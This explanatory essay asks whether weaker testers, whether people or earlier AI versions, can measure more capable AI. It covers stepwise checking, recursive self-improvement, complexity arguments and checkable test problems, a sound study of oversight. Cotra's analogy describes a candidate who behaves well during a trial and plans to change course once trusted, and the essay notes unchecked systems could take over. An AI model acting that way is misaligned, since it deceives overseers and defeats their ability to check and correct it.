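# Can a weaker tester measure gains in intelligence? Small steps, jumps and thresholds

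## The question: can small gains be checked from below?

Examiners usually know more than the people they examine, but in artificial intelligence the tester is now sometimes the less capable party. People test systems that outdo them at some tasks, and developers use one AI system to test the next. Many accounts of how AI could become more capable safely, or at all, assume, perhaps wrongly, that each gain will be small enough for the less capable party to check before anyone makes the next one.

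Suppose a ten-year-old has to find out which of two adults is more capable, and by how much. She can't ask another adult or look at anyone's diplomas.

A child can compare two adults on some tasks even when both are better at them than she is. She can time them on the same jigsaw. She can have them play chess and see who wins, even if she knows only the rules. She can ask each to predict the score of Saturday's match, then check the result. She can multiply 47 by 83 on paper and ask each adult which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 3,901. She might never find them from the product alone, but she can check an answer in a minute. She can't mark an essay on tax law, though. If the adults disagree about how the law treats a loss on a house sale, she can judge only by their tone of voice.

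The child is a *tester*, a person, group or program that measures another agent's ability. She is a *weaker tester* because she is less capable than the adults in the ability she is measuring, though she may be better than them at a video game she plays every day. The jigsaw is a *checkable task*, one whose answer is much easier to verify than to find. The number 3,901 is a *planted problem*, which its author builds from a known answer and so can mark without being able to solve it. Tests also have a *ceiling*, a level of ability above which a test no longer distinguishes between agents. If both adults finish a twelve-piece jigsaw in half a minute, the child has learned almost nothing about which is better.

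The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a harsher version of the example in 2021, in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child designs. The child could ask candidates to explain their strategies, but doesn't understand which strategy is best. Picking the candidate whose decisions are most like the child's would yield a chief executive with an eight-year-old's judgment. If the child gives candidates a trial period in charge, the child can observe only who brought the most happiness or seemed to put the most money in the bank, and a candidate who plans to change course once hired will do well on both counts. Cotra's main concern is motive, since some of her candidates will say anything to get the job, while the ten-year-old's two adults are at least trying their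 best. But the eight-year-old's problem is also partly one of measurement, because little of a chief executive's work consists of checkable tasks, and the results that matter arrive years after the hiring.

### Which is abler, by how much, and is this answer right?

A tester may want to know which of two agents is more capable, how large the difference is, or whether a particular answer is correct. People confuse these questions, but a tester can be able to answer one and not another.

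In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and if asked to guess the next move, he would guess the same one for either man. But his belief that Kasparov is the better player still lets him predict that Kasparov will probably win, and the game can prove that prediction wrong. He compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the destination.

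*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong about reasoning under this kind of ignorance, makes the separation clearer with a thought experiment. Before every move by the chess computer Deep Blue, an observer writes down a probability for each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer has identical expectations of the two programs at any single turn, but very different expectations about how their games will end. This is because an odd-looking move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, while an odd-looking move by RandomBlue is probably just bad. So a tester can form an opinion of an agent's ability without building it up from opinions about its separate answers, but the tester must know what the agent is trying to do and be able to recognise success. The child can recognise checkmate, but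 she has no equivalent for the tax essay, so the method doesn't help her there.

The reverse failure can happen just as easily. If both adults factor 3,901 correctly, the child knows that both answers are right but still cannot tell which adult is more capable.

"By how much" is the hardest of the three to answer. A strong amateur and a world champion might both beat the same beginner in ten chess games out of ten, so the score shows a wide gap but not how wide. In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky proposes as a general rule that people cannot tell apart levels too far above their own, and he recalls someone earnestly telling him that he was really bright and "ought to go to college". He suggests that everything more than about one standard deviation above the observer blurs together, though he calls that figure a wild guess. His evidence is anecdotes and unscored impressions from conversation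 and reading, so it does not establish whether levels blur together on scored tests too.

There may also be no single amount of intelligence to measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argues that reducing this to one linear quantity is always arbitrary. A LessWrong discussion, *mutable levels are path dependent*, raises a problem even within one subject. It ranks Alice above Bob at mathematics if the ideas she produces that he couldn't are worth more, per unit of time, than the ideas he produces that she couldn't. It then asks whether Alice could rank above Bob, Bob above Carol, and Carol above Alice. If that can happen, "abler" doesn't give a consistent ranking of even three people. This is a good reason to define "weaker tester" in terms of one named ability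 at a time.

### Stepwise checking as an argument

The same discussion gives a reason to prefer small differences. It proposes that you can understand the concepts created by someone one level above you, even though you could not have come up with them, but that you cannot understand the concepts of someone two levels up. A ten-year-old cannot examine a professor of tax law, but perhaps she can examine a twelve-year-old, who can examine a fourteen-year-old, and so on up to the professor.

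In *stepwise checking*, ability grows in small gains, and a tester at the level just below verifies each gain before the next is made. A *step* is the difference in ability between one tested version of an agent and the next. Step size therefore depends on how often developers test as well as on how fast ability grows. A developer who tests every tenth version takes far larger steps than one who tests every version. As an argument, stepwise checking needs four premises.

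1. Gains in ability can be divided into small steps.
2. The level just below can measure each step.
3. Errors do not build up over many steps.
4. No gap along the way is wider than the tester's reach.

If all four hold, ability can climb as high as it likes and a competent tester will have checked every gain. The reasoning has the form of a mathematical induction, with a trusted starting point and a rule for passing trust upwards. Write $a_k$ for the ability of version $k$, and $r(a_k)$ for its reach, meaning the largest difference above itself that it can measure. The chain needs

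$$a_{k+1} - a_k \le r(a_k)$$

at every $k$. One exception breaks it. The subtraction also takes for granted that abilities sit on a scale where differences mean something, which is the "by how much" question over again.

The requirement that no gap exceed the tester's reach is stricter than the claim that gains divide into small steps. Growth could divide into small steps almost everywhere and still contain one stretch that no sequence of small steps covers, and checking would fail there.

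The premise about errors is easy to underrate because even rare errors add up over many checks. If each check is right 99 times in 100 and mistakes are independent, the chance that a hundred checks in a row are all right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. Assuming independence is probably too generous, because each version that passes becomes the next examiner, so a faulty version that passes one check carries out the next.

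The sections below test these premises in turn, starting with measurement because small steps are of little use to a tester who cannot measure any of them.

Among AI developers' own plans, Google DeepMind's comes closest to stepwise checking. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "approximate continuity" among their core assumptions, meaning that general capabilities will grow without large jumps as computing power, data and research effort increase. They don't assume the same about growth over calendar time, because they think AI could speed up its own development. Continuity would let them test their safety methods and find mistaken assumptions as capabilities rise, so the methods need not work in advance for systems of any strength.

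A *jump* is a gain between two tested versions that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Shah and colleagues accept such sudden improvements under three conditions. No single jump should take a model from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable. Jumps should be rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort. Each should also stay within a narrow capability, so that weaknesses elsewhere still limit what the model can do. Identifying a jump requires a trend, so researchers need a measure to plot ability against. Besides computing power, they often use *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a language model predicts held-out text before reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, by reward). Lower loss is better, and it is also called log-perplexity.

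Approximate continuity means that the steps will mostly be small. This is a weaker claim than stepwise checking, which requires that the level below can measure them. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between overseer and system widens, and they plan to use AI alongside people to oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

### Recursive self-improvement

The question matters most for *recursive self-improvement*, in which an agent builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one in turn. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design its own successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as a feedback process that can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle increase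 the capacity to make more. The process does not require a program that rewrites its own code.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the process a notation:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is whatever is being improved at version $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback about how well it works, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Ordinary improvement changes the model or its tools and may leave the improver unchanged. Improvement becomes recursive when the improver itself also gets better. Because evaluation is part of the improver's job, a system that cannot tell a better version from a worse one has a defective improver, however many ideas it produces. Liu and colleagues list invalid feedback and the accumulation of errors from round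 to round among the obstacles to reliable recursive improvement. These are the same issues that the premises about measurement and errors cover.

This bears on forecasts of AI in two ways. The first is whether AI can improve itself without an outside judge. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation in which agents grow more intelligent with no external test to select among them. He ruled out genetic algorithms, programs that make random changes and keep the variants that score well, because their scoring rule comes from outside. In a later message, he made the condition stricter by requiring that the parent have sole authority to judge its children. He also doubted that any parent could do this, arguing that an agent able to test a smarter one reliably would already be that smart.

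Whenever a parent system succeeds in building a more intelligent successor, it is a weaker tester judging a stronger system. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that an agent building its own successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that searching for better designs is self-improvement only if some criterion in the loop tracks genuine capability. It also warns that as a system generates more of its own tests, its scores can stop tracking that capability.

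Forecasting models mostly pass over this. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the common approach, which is to write $A$ for an AI system's cognitive capability and use a differential equation to relate the growth of $A$ to its present level. Shah and colleagues discuss a simple case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power $c$, and $A$ stands for the efficiency of the software:

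$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda - \beta + 1$$

The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace, $\lambda$ describes the returns to extra research effort, and $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each gain brings the next one sooner and, in the model, $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date. Shah and colleagues caution that the model leaves out the experiments that real research needs. The model also has no term for verification. If verification takes longer as systems improve, $A$ will rise more slowly than the equation implies, and if verification fails, what rises may be only a score, not $A$.

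The question also matters to forecasts because it bears on whether people can follow the process while it runs. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI systems a growing part in their own safety work. She said people can then either check everything and slow progress down, or stop checking and give the systems the power to take over. She therefore wants ways to establish beforehand that the systems' outputs can be trusted. Stepwise checking would be one such way, with people checking the lowest level themselves and each level checking the next. People would then be relying on all four premises at once, at levels where they could no longer test any of them directly.

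### Thresholds, barriers and limits that people set

Writers on this subject use "threshold" and "barrier" loosely, for things with quite different effects on checking.

A *natural threshold* is a level of ability at which new kinds of performance appear together or suddenly. For example, a child who can sound out only some of the letters gets little from a page, but within months of becoming fluent can use recipes, road signs and game instructions. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers a much higher threshold, at which a program could improve itself without limit. He calls it "universality" and contrasts it with the "bootstrap fallacy", sceptics' name for the idea of unlimited self-improvement after decades of programs that learned for a while and then stopped improving. In a 1959 passage that Shah and colleagues quote, Good similarly speculated that no mechanical brain would be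 really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the transition after that would be very short. A natural threshold casts doubt on the premise about gaps, because the version just below it may be unable to measure the version just above.

A *barrier* is a region that small improvements cannot cross, because every small change there fails or makes the agent worse. Someone who types quickly with two fingers would eventually be faster at touch-typing, but moving any one finger to its proper keys slows them down at first. If they keep only the changes that help immediately, they will type with two fingers for life. Hall wonders whether a single mind, even with unlimited time to learn, might similarly become so set in its ways that it gets stuck at a "local maximum" of knowledge, where every nearby change looks like a loss. Stepwise checking requires small steps, and no series of small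 steps crosses a barrier. The agent either stops improving there or crosses in one leap, which nobody can check in parts.

A *policy threshold* is a level of measured ability that a developer or government fixes in advance as the point for stopping, testing or adding safeguards. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is a similar threshold. Nothing special happens in the body at that figure, and legislators chose it because they needed a line somewhere. Shah and colleagues describe the AI counterpart, in which a developer defines the capability at which misuse could occur and ties it to a score on a set of tests. A policy threshold can sit at a natural threshold, well short of one, or where no natural threshold exists. The police can enforce the alcohol limit because a breathalyser's reading doesn't depend on whether the officer is sober. There is no such instrument for a limit on ability unless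 the tester, who may be the weaker party, can build a test and mark it.

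## The argument that no agent can test a smarter one

Stepwise checking needs a tester that can measure intelligence at least slightly above its own. Mahoney argued in his 2008 challenge to the SL4 mailing list that no such tester is possible. If he was right, the reach $r(a_k)$ is zero for every agent, and stepwise checking fails at the first step, however small developers make it.

Mahoney gave arguments on both sides. He noted that evolution had produced brains able to learn about $10^9$ bits of knowledge from only $10^7$ bits of genetic information, so people might be able to understand their own code. Against this, he claimed that the tester would "already be that smart", and he applied the claim to producing a smarter agent as well as testing one. He also said that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer)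 cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Five days later he added that tests such as winning an election only rely on the intelligence of a large group.

Mahoney defined self-improvement narrowly. His definition rules out an outside judge and, as he explained in September 2008, any outside information that was missing at the start. This excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. The term is now used much more loosely. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for super-exponential or fully autonomous growth. A developer who trains on outside data and grades each model with tests that people wrote doesn't meet Mahoney's definition, so proving his kind of self-improvement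 impossible would not show that the developer's models must stop improving. His claim about testing is broader, though, and would apply even to the ten-year-old and her two adults.

### "Already be that smart"

Chess is a counterexample to both the claim that no agent can produce a smarter one and the claim that no agent can test a smarter one. Deep Blue's programmers played much worse than Kasparov, yet they built a program that beat him in 1997, and anyone who knew the rules could see that it had won.

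Mahoney defended the testing half in 2009 by asking how a tester who isn't smarter than the test taker could know that the answers are right. The child can't know this about the essay on tax law. But a correspondent named Luke offered RSA encryption as a case where the tester can. RSA uses a public key to lock messages and a private key to open them, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out a well-chosen private key from a public one. A tester can generate both keys, hand over the public one with an encrypted message, ask for the private one, and mark the answer in a moment. Luke also proposed giving the AI a lab full of standard ingredients, telling it to make something that would get him high, and grading it an hour after delivery.

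Mahoney didn't deny that the tester could check a key. He asked how the tester should judge an AI that says it needs $10^{100}$ years because there is no faster method than the known ones. That might be true, or the AI might be too weak to find a faster method, and the tester can't tell which. The objection is fair, but a weaker tester can still recognise a success when it gets one.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveys the limits on self-improving software and tries to prove by contradiction the half of the argument about producing a smarter agent. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself into a version that does. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no program can rewrite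 itself into one that solves more problems.

The proof depends on using "can" in two senses. If "can" covers whatever a program might do after any amount of rewriting, then a newborn can already read. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) mocks this as the idea that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". A tester wants to know what an agent can do now, in the time the test allows, and in that sense a child can exceed its parent.

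The premise about IQ is true, but it doesn't apply to every test. An IQ score is a position within a population. With the usual mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15, about one person in 76 billion would score 200. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so a test designer has nobody to calibrate against. A commenter in the online discussion *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ* accepts that someone might engineer a much smarter human, but argues that IQ would then stop being a useful measure of that person. The child's jigsaw avoids this problem because we can time how long someone takes to solve it without comparing them to a population.

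### Armstrong's reply, and the wisdom of crowds

Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the list, thought the pieces Mahoney wanted already existed separately. In the passage Mahoney quotes, Armstrong said he had shown self-improvement without evolution in "dumb models", and approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He admitted there was a "big hole" between the two, because nobody had shown that self-improvement without evolution works at human level or higher. He expected that only practice would settle the question.

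Mahoney was unconvinced by models in which agents are artificially handicapped and then repair themselves. The agents would have to be able to tell whether their offspring had lost the handicap, and whether they could do so was the point in dispute. They would also never exceed their original level.

Simple self-improving programs exist, but their gains tend to run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and then optimises its own code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. In 2007, Hall acknowledged that the experiments so far supported the sceptics. But a program like this can easily measure whether its successor is faster. It stalls because it has no more improvements to find, so a better test wouldn't help.

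Three months after issuing his challenge, Mahoney posted a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", with a draft paper that tried to define self-improvement rigorously. He soon conceded that he couldn't use his definition to distinguish recursive self-improvement from an ordinary program whose output gets better the longer it runs. So Armstrong was right that dumb models exist, but we can learn very little from them about clever ones.

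Mahoney objected that most of the tests people on the list had suggested for above-human intelligence, such as winning an election or producing a blockbuster film, depend on the judgement of voters or film-goers. He argued that such a group is collectively more intelligent than any individual, and asked how anyone could then test for an intelligence greater than that of all humanity together.

This misunderstands what the crowd contributes. Film-goers only have to know whether they enjoyed the film, even though a million of them together could not write it. A crowd can therefore be a weaker tester too, so the premise fails. Elections and box-office takings are still poor tests of intelligence, since money, luck and good looks contribute to success in both. Armstrong did call his measures approximate.

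### Can a program print a more complex program?

The *algorithmic complexity* of something, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating ones and zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them all. A million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to specify them is usually to write them out.

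Suppose program A prints program B. Then A is a description of B, so B's shortest description should be no longer than A's. A program therefore can't print a more complex one, and if more intelligence requires more complexity, it can't print a more intelligent one. This would directly limit what an agent can build, not what it can test. But if no agent could build a better one, stepwise checking would have no steps to check.

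In the thread Mahoney had started, Peter de Blanc replied with a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Suppose the first machine has complexity $K$. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but there are fewer than $2^{K+1}$ programs of length $K$ or less, so the line must eventually reach a machine whose complexity is greater than $K$. The parent of the first such machine has complexity $K$ or less, so it has printed something more complex than itself.

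That refutes the premise as Mahoney worded it. A weaker theorem survives, as Thomas McCabe pointed out in the same exchange:

$$K(\text{output}) \le K(\text{program}) + K(\text{input}) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. De Blanc's machines stay within this allowance. Anyone can specify the machine numbered $n$ by giving the first machine and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the millionth machine may be some 20 bits more complex than the first. Mahoney later arrived at the same rate. According to Yampolskiy, he proved that the complexity of a self-improving program after $n$ versions is at most $O(\log n)$, meaning that it grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of versions. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

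De Blanc's machine doesn't show that self-improvement is possible either, since the millionth copy is no smarter than the first and only has a longer number stamped on it. The argument fails instead because complexity isn't the same as ability. McCabe observed that a billion PCs have roughly the same complexity as one, at least compared with the difference in what they can do. Yudkowsky imagines a program that evolves $10^{44}$ simulated organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, it is no more complex than the program. The quickest way to raise a program's complexity would be to make a few million random changes, which wouldn't make it smarter.

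Years later, a Twitter user called Anton revived the argument to claim that recursive self-improvement is impossible. He measured intelligence by how well a program predicts, and assumed that a better predictor must be more complex. Critics on LessWrong disputed the assumption. One of them described two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second is simpler and predicts better, because it calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of lunar gravity.

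A more sympathetic reader revised Anton's claim to make it true. Let $p_1$ be the shortest program that reaches a certain accuracy. Any more accurate program also reaches that accuracy, so it can't be shorter than $p_1$. But this supports Anton's argument only if a self-improving AI starts out as the shortest possible program for its level, and it's hard to see why the first one people write would be.

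The measure also ignores time. One critic compared AlphaZero, a program that learns the board game Go by playing itself, after one game and after $10^{20}$ games. The two versions have the same source code except for a few characters that set the number of games, but anyone who needs a strong opponent soon will care which one they get. The same critic agreed with Anton on one point. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, no agent can build a successor clever enough to deduce how it landed. Some facts can only be learned by observation, which Mahoney's definition rules out but real developers can use.

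### What a parent can prove about its child

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) comes much closer to a theorem that supports Mahoney. It ranks idealised AGIs (artificial general intelligences) by the *ordinals* they can recognise. Ordinals extend the whole numbers past infinity, so after 0, 1, 2 and the rest comes $\omega$, then $\omega + 1$, and so on. Alexander represents ordinals with programs that print other programs. A program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing therefore stands for 0, one that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that runs for ever, printing a program for every whole number, stands for $\omega$. An AGI's level, written $|X|$, is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it knows to belong to this system.

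Suppose that $X$ creates $Y$, that both know only truths, and that $X$ knows $Y$'s code and knows that $Y$ is truthful. Then $|X| > |Y|$. The proof is short:

1. From $Y$'s code, $X$ can write a program $P$ that prints everything $Y$ would ever list as belonging to the system.
2. Since $X$ knows that $Y$ is truthful, $X$ knows that everything on the list belongs, and therefore that $P$ belongs too.
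3. $P$'s ordinal equals $Y$'s level, and $X$'s level must exceed the ordinal of any program that $X$ knows to belong.

A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a line of lone parents, each certain of its child in this way, must end.

Alexander acknowledges that the child may be far faster than its parent and better at solving problems, and that the theorem does not apply if two parents each write part of the child's code and keep it secret from the other. He also acknowledges that the idealised AGIs know every logical consequence of what they know, which no real system does.

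The theorem applies only if $X$ *knows* that $Y$ is truthful. No exam provides that knowledge, however good the evidence, so the theorem doesn't cover a parent that has only marked its child's answers. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy lists among the obstacles, is limited in a similar way. It rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent, but Yampolskiy grants that a program designed with a specific goal in mind can avoid this problem.

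A weaker tester can therefore avoid both theorems by settling for evidence, but it will sometimes be wrong. Its mistakes can build up from version to version, and Yampolskiy adds that faults that don't harm performance are very hard to detect. He also suggests that understanding a system may take exponentially more intelligence as the system grows more complex, so a system that could analyse itself completely at the start could lose that ability by improving. If so, a tester that relied on reading its successor's code might be able to check less as the versions got better, while one that relied on tasks with checkable answers would be less affected.

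### Testing the ability to build the next version

Even a tester that can mark answers has to decide which abilities to test. A regress objection on this point appears in the comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO* (2009), a LessWrong post about AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program, which learned new heuristics, or rules of thumb. One commenter argued that if people have any way to tell whether a change to an AI is a bug or an improvement, an AI can use the same method. Another replied that people don't do it by thought alone, and that trying out each new version in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) wouldn't work for recursive self-improvement, because the main thing to test in version $N+1$ is its ability to create version $N+2$. That requires testing $N+2$, which requires creating $N+3$, and so on without end.

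The reply was that abilities are correlated closely enough for the tester to stop early. To find out whether $N+1$ can program to an exact specification, version $N$ can set it other programming tasks that $N$ finds difficult but whose results $N$ can verify. $N$ can also ask for verifiable insight into questions that it has failed to answer but suspects a somewhat more intelligent agent could.

That is how people handle the same regress. A university hiring a professor to train researchers doesn't wait to see how the students' students turn out. The reply does replace a logical problem with a factual one, because it works only if the related tasks keep predicting the ability to build a good successor. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "correlation obstacle" for the possibility that none of the properties people would like to amplify correlates with the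 ability to design better systems. Even if some do, one version might be better at chess and the next at poker, and the tester would have to decide whether that was progress. The link might also hold between versions 5 and 6 but fail between versions 50 and 51, and version 5 has no way to check that later step.

EURISKO is a weak example of checking, because Lenat never released the source code and the post's author knew of nobody who had confirmed the results.

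### Who chooses the hard problems?

Mahoney had seen that checkable tasks offer a way around the argument before Luke pointed it out. In June 2008 he suggested several, including factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes and finding a smaller program that outputs a given snapshot of Wikipedia. He also imagined an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays it at chess, on the understanding that the loser dies. He noted that the copy might break the agreement and kill its opponent after losing its queen. Chess also can't measure any further improvement once both agents play perfectly. Checkers has the same limit, since researchers have already worked out perfect play. Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid this limit.

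But he thought there was a deeper difficulty, which was that no problem is provably hard. People believe a problem is hard because many others have tried it and failed, so solving it shows only that the solver is slightly more intelligent than that group. Taken literally, the claim about proof is false. His own example, the halting problem, is a counterexample, because Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 2009 Mahoney made the more careful claim that no class of problems is known to be both hard to solve and easy to check. Under the usual definitions that is still true, because an example would prove P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

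Even with a proof of the conjecture, a tester wouldn't know which questions to set. In the subset-sum problem, for example, the task is to find some numbers in a list that add up to zero. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Yet a child could solve it for some lists. If the list is the whole numbers from 1 to a million, there is obviously no solution, and if someone adds −1 to the list, the solution is −1 and 1. The proof would guarantee that hard lists exist, but the tester would still have to find them. Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

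The claim that no agent can test a smarter one is too strong. Multiplying two random primes takes no more intelligence when they have 1,000 digits than when they have ten, but the product is much harder to factor. The tester can also try each problem first and keep the ones it fails. Mahoney thought it a weakness that solving those problems would show an agent to be only slightly more intelligent than whoever had failed them. But stepwise checking only needs to detect slight gains, since each version is supposed to be slightly more intelligent than the last. He also suspected that contests between parent and child would be too noisy to weed out worse children, which is an objection more to the size of the step than to the choice of problems.

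His worry is partly justified, because a tester can't tell from its failures alone why it failed. A problem that defeats version $N$ may be just beyond its ability, far beyond it, or unsolvable, and $N$ may be unable to tell which. If $N+1$ then solves half of the problems that defeated $N$, this shows that $N+1$ is better at those problems, but not how large the improvement is. It may not even show that $N+1$ is more capable in general. For example, if every problem is a number to factor, a program that can factor quickly but do nothing else would solve them all.

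## Writing tests whose answers are easier to check than to find

A weaker tester can examine a stronger agent with planted problems in five steps.

1. Choose a family of tasks in which an answer is easy to check, and in which finding one gets much harder as the task gets bigger.
2. Pick an answer at random and build a problem around it.
3. Make the problem big enough that the agent might fail.
4. Mark the agent's answer by the rules of the task, since an answer that differs from the planted one may still be right.
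5. Give the same problems to weaker agents, and try them yourself, to confirm that they defeat everyone they should.

### Two primes and a calculator

The ten-year-old can do this with a pocket calculator and a list of prime numbers. She multiplies 7,919 by 9,973 and asks each adult which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 78,976,187. Both numbers are prime, so no other pair works and there is no small factor to find quickly. An adult who tries dividing by each prime in turn will reach 7,919 on the thousandth try, which takes nearly three hours at ten seconds a try. The child can check the answer with one multiplication. She should also give the problem to her classmates, because if one of them solves it before lunch, she won't learn much about the adults from it.

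The tester can make the problem harder with almost no extra work. Someone who factors $N$ by trial division may have to try numbers up to $\sqrt{N}$, so adding two digits to $N$ means roughly ten times as many numbers to try. Multiplying the factors takes the tester only slightly longer.

RSA, the company founded by the inventors of RSA encryption, set a public test of this kind in 1991. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, by Peter Hall, describes how the company published a list of products of two secret primes and offered cash prizes for factoring them. A team factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, reportedly after several months' work on thousands of computers. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with one division. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026)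 gives the two primes of a 270-digit number, which Weis factored later that month with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing.

Division confirms Lu's answer but doesn't show how he found it. He mentioned only "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke, and Cognition's own AI, Devin, gave a conflicting account. The RSA-896 result came from a combination of a person's skill, an AI's programming, older software and a lot of hardware. A codebreaker needs only the factors, but a tester who wants to measure one agent also has to control what help, time and computing power it gets.

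### Problems that are quick to check

In computer science, *NP* is the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Factoring is in NP, and so is finding a way out of a maze, because anyone can walk a proposed route and see whether it leads out. A weak tester can mark answers to any problem in NP, but the problem may not be hard, because NP also includes problems that are quick to solve.

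Warren Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)*, proposed to build intelligence tests entirely from such problems. Each test consists of two fast programs. A problem generator produces a problem $P_k$ together with secret data $D_k$, which the agent never sees. A solution checker reads both, along with the agent's answer $A_k$, and gives a score $S_k$ of zero or more. The agent's result after time $T$ is

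$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k(P_k, D_k, A_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of problems it has finished by then. In the child's test $P_k$ is 78,976,187 and $D_k$ is the pair of primes.

Smith insisted on quick checking because otherwise a tester can't justify the scores to a sceptic, and may not be able to work them out. His longer version, *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, argues that many ordinary IQ questions fail this requirement. A candidate asked what comes after 1, 3, 7, 13 could defend 19 (every other prime, if 1 counts as prime) or 21 (from the formula $n^2 - n + 1$). An examiner who accepts only one of these is partly testing whether the candidate thinks like the examiner.

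The tests can cover more than arithmetic. In one of Smith's examples, the tester scrambles a Rubik's cube with $D$ random moves and gives a solution of $M$ moves a score of $12D/(1+M)$, rounded up. After a ten-move scramble, a solution in 11 moves scores 10 and a solution in 23 moves scores 5. The tester can grade these solutions without ever having solved a cube. In another example, the agent must integrate a formula. Integration can take ingenuity, but the tester only has to differentiate the answer, which is routine, and compare the result with the original formula.

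Smith thought that an agent able to answer any NP question would be a better mathematician, physicist and programmer than any human, even if it could do nothing else. One of his sample questions was to prove the Riemann hypothesis in less than 200 pages. He also warned against setting only the hardest problems. Weak and strong agents would both fail nearly all of them, so the tester needs problems in a range of sizes to tell the agents apart.

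### Questioning a stronger prover

Some answers have no proof short enough for a tester to read. A proof that White can force a win from some chess position, for example, might have to include a reply to every possible move by Black at every turn. An *interactive proof* replaces the long written proof with a conversation between a verifier and a prover. The verifier has little computing power but can choose questions at random. The prover can have unlimited computing power and may lie.

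Suppose a machine has two switches, $x$ and $y$, each set to 0 (off) or 1 (on), and pays out $2x + 3y + 4xy$ pounds. An adult claims that the payouts for all possible settings add up to £14. The child could check this by adding four payouts, but with 30 switches there would be more than a billion, so she would need a method that avoids adding them all.

1. She asks for the total as a formula in $x$ alone, with the two settings of $y$ already added together. The adult gives $8x + 3$. At $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ this comes to 3 and 11, which add up to 14, as claimed.
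2. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 57, and puts it in for $x$. No switch has a setting of 57, but the algebra still works. The adult's formula gives 459.
3. She asks for the payout as a formula in $y$, with $x$ fixed at 57. The adult gives $231y + 114$. At $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ this comes to 114 and 345, which add up to 459.
4. She picks a random number for $y$, say 20, and works out the original payout formula herself with $x = 57$ and $y = 20$. She gets 4,734. The adult's last formula also gives 4,734, so she accepts the claim.

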